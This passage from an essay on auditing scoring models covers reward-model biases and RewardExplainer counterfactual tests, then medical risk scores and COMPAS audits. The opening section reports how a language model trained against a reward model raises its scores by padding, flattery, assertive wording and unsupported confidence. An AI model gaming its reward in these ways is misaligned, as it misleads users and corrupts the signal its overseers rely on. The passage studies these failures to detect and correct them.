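With $\rho=0.6$ and $s^2=1$, this is about 0.37. Length gets a positive weight because it provides information about quality that the noisy measure misses. The weight is zero if the model can measure quality perfectly. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation of this kind, in which length had no effect on preferences but an ordinary regression gave it a weight of about 0.53. That weight helps predict ratings of existing answers, but a language model trained on the resulting scores can raise them by padding its answers.

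Preferred answers may be only slightly longer than rejected ones in the original data. In a public Anthropic collection of about 169,000 answer pairs, Oprea and Bâra found that preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training against a reward model greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data.

A feature that correlates only weakly with preference may still be relevant. In the same collection, preferred and rejected answers were almost equally similar in meaning to the request, and almost equally likely to contain a refusal. Yet Oprea and Bâra improved their best reward model by giving it four such features as additional inputs. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen preferred answer scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, rose from 0.74 to 0.84 with all four. When they added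 only one feature, it rose to 0.77 with length, 0.80 with toxicity, 0.76 with refusal and 0.79 with similarity. Oprea and Bâra suggest that the features matter in combination with each other and with the text. For example, a refusal may be good in reply to a dangerous request and bad in reply to a harmless one, and a single correlation averages over both.

Treating every correlation as a bias can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that reduced the correlation between length and reward. Both also made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on requests where people preferred the longer answer.

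### Changing one feature and scoring again

A better test is to change one feature, leave the rest of the answer alone and see whether the score changes. Like swapping the colours in chess, this checks a relation between two scores. For example, adding a sentence that contributes nothing to the answer should not raise its score.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of three reward models' preferences by editing answers. Given two answers to the same request, a language model proposes a feature that might explain why one scored higher, such as an ordered list of steps. Another language model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

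Most explanations failed. For one reward model, features from a fixed list passed in 21% of cases and GPT-4o's suggestions in 36%. The best version of RewardExplainer, which learned from earlier test results, reached 48%. Yet its explanations correctly predicted which answer the reward model preferred 92% of the time. A feature can therefore predict the reward model's choice very well without the score depending on it in the expected way. Some failures may also be due to the rewriting, since it is hard to add a list of steps without changing anything else.

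From 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues identified six features that another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, seemed to reward without good reason: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, mentioning related topics, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. They illustrate these with a question about a program whose accuracy should be around 70%, varying by about 2 points. The plain answer is that the user can expect around 70%. One rewrite changes "can" to "should", which sounds more certain. Another puts confidence in the estimate at 80–90%, a figure that nothing in the question supports.

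The last two features show why an auditor cannot just count hedging words. A score can rise because hedging looks precise or because an answer without hedging sounds decisive, and either increase may be appropriate. If the answer had repeated the 2-point variation given in the question, the stated uncertainty would have made it more useful and justified a higher score. Adding and removing a feature shows whether the score depends on it, but someone still has to judge whether that dependence is appropriate.

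He and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models by adding one of the suspect features to each answer that people had rejected and training the models to keep preferring the better answer. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. However, training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing the features. A stronger reward model's accuracy rose from 76.9% to 78.0%, compared with 77.6% using ordinary data. On a test of general judgement, RM-Mistral-7B lost 1.3 points.

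Correcting one feature can also shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that once length no longer raises a language model's score, training will push the model toward other ways of raising it, most likely flattering the user and sounding confident. If an auditor finds that a correction has removed the effect of length, they therefore have to retest the other features on answers the model wrote after being trained with the corrected scores.

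## Simple scores as checks on learned models in medicine and criminal justice

A reward model may favour long answers because longer answers tended to be better in its training data. Hospital records can mislead a learned model in the same way, and the real outcomes may not expose the error. Unlike the result of a finished chess game, which follows from the moves, a patient's survival depends partly on treatment, which doctors choose according to how ill they think the patient is.

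### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why the project rejected its most accurate model, a neural network. On one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86, meaning it assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to a survivor 86% of the time. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features to a probability, had an AUC of only 0.77.

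Another method in the project produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In an invented example, suppose 20% of asthmatics would die with ordinary care but only 6% die in intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. The records contain only the 6% and the 11%, so a model that learns them perfectly will recommend sending asthmatics home, where their risk is at least 20%.

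The researchers concluded that the network must have learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix this, such as retraining the network without asthmatics, but they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They therefore chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

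Comparing the models' scores would not have revealed this error, because all of them presumably gave asthmatics a low risk. The test patients' outcomes would have seemed to confirm that low risk, because those patients had received the same special treatment. Premise 3 fails in this way when a rule and a network learn from the same misleading data. The readable rule helped only because someone with medical knowledge could read it and object.

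Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 10.9% had died. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j,k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k).$$

Here *p* is the probability of death, and a doctor can look at a graph of each term. On the test patients, the model had an AUC of 0.858, higher than logistic regression (0.843) and two methods that combine many decision trees (0.846 and 0.849), so it was readable without being less accurate than these methods.

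The graphs showed the asthma effect again, as well as a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may receive more care and receive it earlier. Caruana's AAAS abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, but that nobody knew because the rule-based system had no rule about it. An auditor who relied on the rules in the 1990s would have corrected the asthma effect but missed the chest-pain effect.

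Doctors can delete or redraw a suspicious curve, but the correction may lower the model's measured accuracy, because the test data contain the same pattern. Whether the pattern is an error depends on what the model is used for. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the uncorrected model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to predict outcomes under the usual treatment. The model needs correcting before anyone uses it to choose the treatment.

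### Six early warning scores on the same patients

Hospitals also use scores to detect when patients on a ward are getting worse. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, is a written rule that staff can apply without a computer by adding up points for a patient's vital signs. Commercial scores draw on more of the electronic record. The most widely available one in the United States is the Epic Deterioration Index, made by Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. Epic has not published how the index works, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (2021).

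Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared three written scores with three commercial ones on 362,926 hospital stays at seven sites of the Yale New Haven Health System. A patient counted as deteriorating if they died on the ward or went from there to intensive care within 24 hours.

A score that raises more alarms will catch more of these patients, so the researchers matched the alarm thresholds to those of NEWS. For the moderate threshold, they aimed for each score to catch about half of the observations that preceded a deterioration. For the high threshold, they aimed for a false alarm on about 1.5% of the other observations. The table below therefore shows the share of justified alarms for each score under roughly equal conditions, except that MEWS caught only 44% at the moderate threshold.

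| Score | Type | AUC | Justified alarms, moderate | Justified alarms, high | Median warning, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Commercial | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Written | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Written | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Commercial | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic index | Commercial | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 1 hour |
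| MEWS | Written | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 5 hours |

The learned model eCART clearly performed best. At the moderate threshold, it flagged 41,540 fewer stays than NEWS and missed only 66 more of the 16,693 deteriorations. But NEWS had a higher AUC than Epic's index at all seven sites. Even eCART's alarms were mostly false, partly because deterioration is rare (the published rates imply that it followed about 1% of observations).

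NEWS serves here as a benchmark, like the commercial backgammon machine that Berliner's program beat. A hospital has little reason to prefer a secret score that does worse than a free one. The comparison does not show why one score does better than another, but Edelson and colleagues offer two likely reasons for eCART's lead. Its method handles combinations of features and missing values well, and it uses dozens of additional inputs. None of the other scores use two of the most important, the highest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours. A written score that included these additional inputs might narrow the gap.

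The result is weaker because the researchers' affiliations include AgileMD, the company behind eCART, and because Epic's index appeared to do better than NEWS in earlier studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to an emergency team as deterioration, and staff who could see Epic's score may have called the team because of it. Each such call would have counted as a success for the index. Staff could also see the Epic and Rothman scores in Edelson and colleagues' study, whereas the researchers calculated the other four afterwards, but the results were similar at sites with and without mobile alerts.

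Developers still treat the written scores as the baseline to improve on. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) presents a learned model to address the weaknesses of NEWS2, which raises many false alarms and ignores age, frailty and laboratory results.

### Two features against COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, point out that COMPAS came from years of sociological research rather than machine learning. But an outside auditor faces much the same problem as with a neural network, because only the scores are available.

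Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with people and with a simple formula. In the first test, 462 people saw seven facts about a defendant and guessed whether that person would commit another crime within two years (Popular Science, *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*). They were right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65% (Criminal Legal News, *Risk Assessment Software Biased and No Better Human Behavior Prediction*). The formula used only age and the total number of previous convictions. It almost exactly matched COMPAS in accuracy and bias (Chicago Policy Review, *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*).

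Dressel and Farid contrasted their two features with COMPAS's 137. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant replied that most of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. This objection makes the contrast less striking but does not change the accuracy figures. The company also objected that the study lacked an independent validation sample. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with people and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms did better than people on three other datasets.

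Two scores can be equally accurate and still flag different people. Suppose 450 of 1,000 defendants reoffend, and COMPAS and a simple rule each flag 450 people:

| Who flags the defendant | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 225 | 125 | 350 |
| Only COMPAS | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Only the simple rule | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Neither | 125 | 325 | 450 |
| **Total** | **450** | **550** | **1,000** |

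The two scores are each correct for 650 people and each wrongly flag 175, but for 200 defendants the prediction depends on which score the court uses. Two scores that are both right in a share *p* of cases can disagree in up to 2(1 − *p*) of them, if *p* is at least one half. This limit is 2% of cases at 99% accuracy and 70% at 65% accuracy. When both scores are often wrong, equal accuracy is therefore little evidence that they agree about an individual defendant.

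The match in accuracy suggests that COMPAS gains little from its additional inputs. COMPAS may still not rely on age and previous convictions, since Rudin and colleagues found only a weak connection between its scores and criminal history after accounting for age.

### How a regression can mistake age for race

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, based on scores from Broward County, Florida, that it had obtained through a public records request. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes ProPublica's method. Part of the evidence was a regression that predicted the COMPAS score from race, age, criminal history and other factors. Race had a large effect, which ProPublica took as a sign of bias.

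The regression served as a reference for an unbiased score, which would be the same for people of the same age and history whatever their race. This works only if the regression describes the effect of age correctly. Rudin and colleagues argued that it did not, because ProPublica had sorted everyone into three broad age bands.

Researchers estimated the effect of age on COMPAS's raw scores by plotting the scores against age and tracing the lowest ones. They assumed that at most ages at least one person has no other risk factors, so the lowest score reflects age alone. For the violence score, this minimum falls by about 0.205 points a year up to age 22, by about 0.07 a year from 22 to 34, and more slowly after that. Grouping all young adults into a single age band would hide the steepest part of this decline.

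This can create a false finding. Suppose a score depends only on age and follows their curve, which gives about −2.29 at age 20 and −2.79 at age 24. Group A has three 20-year-olds for every 24-year-old, and group B has the reverse, so their average scores are −2.41 and −2.67. In a regression that includes only the group and an age band covering both ages, belonging to group A will appear to raise the score by 0.25 points, but the group effect is zero if the regression uses exact ages.

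The same mechanism could have operated in Broward County, where the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Rudin and colleagues therefore subtracted their age curve from the COMPAS scores and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. For the general score, adding race lowered a linear model's typical error only from 0.573 to 0.562, and the improvement was about as small with three methods more flexible than that one. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

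Such a small gain in accuracy does not show that the difference between the racial groups is negligible. If a feature divides people into two groups and shifts the score by δ, adding it to a linear model can lower the mean squared error by at most δ²/4. The drop here is 0.573² − 0.562², or about 0.0125, so δ must be at least 0.22 points. On Rudin and colleagues' curve for the general score, that equals about four years of age for a defendant under 33. The shift need not mean that COMPAS uses race, because it could come from questionnaire answers that the researchers did not have, such as those about work and education.

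Their age curve is also a hypothesis that nobody outside Northpointe can verify. The company objected to their account of how age enters the formula, and they replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

ProPublica also found, without relying on the regression, that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown the score to be biased. *What is “Fair”?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains the more basic difficulty that a score cannot satisfy every standard of fairness when groups have different rates of rearrest.

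A flag can mean the same thing in two groups and still produce a higher rate of false alarms in the group with more rearrests. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. In both, a score flags 60% of those who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. If 500 people in the first group are rearrested, the score flags 300 of them and 200 others, which is 40% of those who are not rearrested. If 400 in the second group are rearrested, it flags 240 of them and 160 others, or 27% of those who are not. Rudin and colleagues found a gap of this kind even with a rule that flags everyone aged 24 or under. Its false alarm rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. The gap for COMPAS was larger, so age alone may not account for all of it.

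### Fitting one model to the scores and another to the outcomes

ProPublica's regression described only the scores. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, add a second model that describes what happened to the same people. The first, the mimic model, is a surrogate fitted to the scores. The second, the outcome model, predicts whether each person reoffended. Both are sums of curves like the pneumonia model, with the same features and the same data, so an auditor can subtract one curve from the other:

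$$d_j(x)=f_j^{\text{score}}(x)-f_j^{\text{outcome}}(x).$$

If *d* is positive for some value of a feature, the score assigns more risk to that value than the outcomes support. Both models must use the same scale, so the researchers first transform any score that does not rise in line with the observed risk. They also calculate margins of error for the difference. The auditor does not need to have access to the scoring program or decide in advance which feature to suspect.

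Tan and colleagues checked the method on scores whose workings they partly knew. One was a published formula that estimates the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon by adding 3, 1 and 1 points for three features. The mimic model recovered those weights and gave the other features zero weight. Another was a Chicago police score, which the police had said used only eight features. Tan and colleagues supplied 16, and the mimic model gave the other eight no importance.

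For COMPAS, the mimic model's curves closely matched the outcome curves for number of previous offences and for ages 20 to 70. Compared with the outcomes, the mimic model overstated risk for Black defendants and for women, and understated it for white defendants and for men. It gave low risk to people aged 18 and 19, although their outcomes showed the highest risk of any age. This difference is uncertain because only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20.

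These findings depend on how well the mimic model reproduces COMPAS, and its fit was poor. Its typical error was 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If all ten scores were equally common, an error of that size would leave about half of their variance unexplained. More flexible models did no better, and adding data on 3,000 more people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so the data probably lacked some information that COMPAS uses.

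Tan and colleagues propose a test for missing features that affect both the score and the outcome. If such a feature exists, the model of the score and the model of the outcome should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they examined.

Rudin and colleagues think Tan and colleagues probably chose the right type of model, but object that missing features can distort the curves for the features that remain. If 18-year-olds tend to give different answers on the questionnaire, a model without those answers will attribute their effect to age. The two groups disagree about the youngest defendants, to whom Rudin and colleagues' curve assigns the highest scores. Missing questionnaire answers might also explain the finding on race. ProPublica's age bands cannot explain it,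 because the mimic model fits a flexible curve to age.

### Outcomes that arrive late and depend on the decision

An auditor can look up the correct result of an endgame in a tablebase at once, but has to wait two years to check a COMPAS prediction. Loan outcomes also take time, so Tan and colleagues used only loans from 2007 to 2011, which had already matured, to study Lending Club's credit scores. By the time outcomes are known, the people and institutions may have changed. UNM Institute for Social Research's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) gives this as the reason jails must keep revalidating such tools.

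Decisions based on a score also change the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a warning score flags 200 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate without help, so half of the alarms are justified. If staff respond and prevent 60 of these deteriorations, the records will show only 40, and 80% of the alarms will look false. The response to an alarm can also make a false alarm look justified. Edelson and colleagues' study counted a transfer to intensive care as deterioration, so if a doctor transferred a patient because of an alarm, the alarm counted as justified even if the patient would have recovered on the ward.

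Edelson and colleagues cite a small study at Stanford University in which patients whose Epic score crossed the alert threshold appeared less likely to need emergency care than patients who stayed below it. This is more plausibly because the alerts brought help in time than because the score ranks patients the wrong way round. Detention has a similar effect, since a defendant in jail has little opportunity to commit the crime the score predicted.

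In chess, an auditor can return to the same position and try another move. Doctors cannot go back and treat the same patient differently, and Caruana and colleagues note that varying treatment at random just to collect better data is usually unethical. A single outcome also proves little about a probability. If a patient with a predicted risk of 30% survives, the prediction may still have been right, so auditors can check it only over groups of similar patients. In criminal justice, the recorded outcomes are also unreliable because they are arrests, not crimes. Tan and colleagues warn that past discrimination may have biased the outcomes in their data. If the police arrest one group more readily, a score that predicts arrests perfectly will overstate that group's risk of offending.

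Some checks don't require data on outcomes. According to COMPAS's documentation, only age and age at first arrest can lower the score, so Rudin and colleagues reasoned that information missing from their data could explain a score that looked too high but was unlikely to explain one that looked too low. They found several people with long criminal records and very low scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, but received the lowest possible score for violence. They could not determine whether someone had entered the data wrongly, because the formula is secret.

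Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, found a mistake on his COMPAS form, but only after he had been refused parole. He could not get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the mistake had affected his score.
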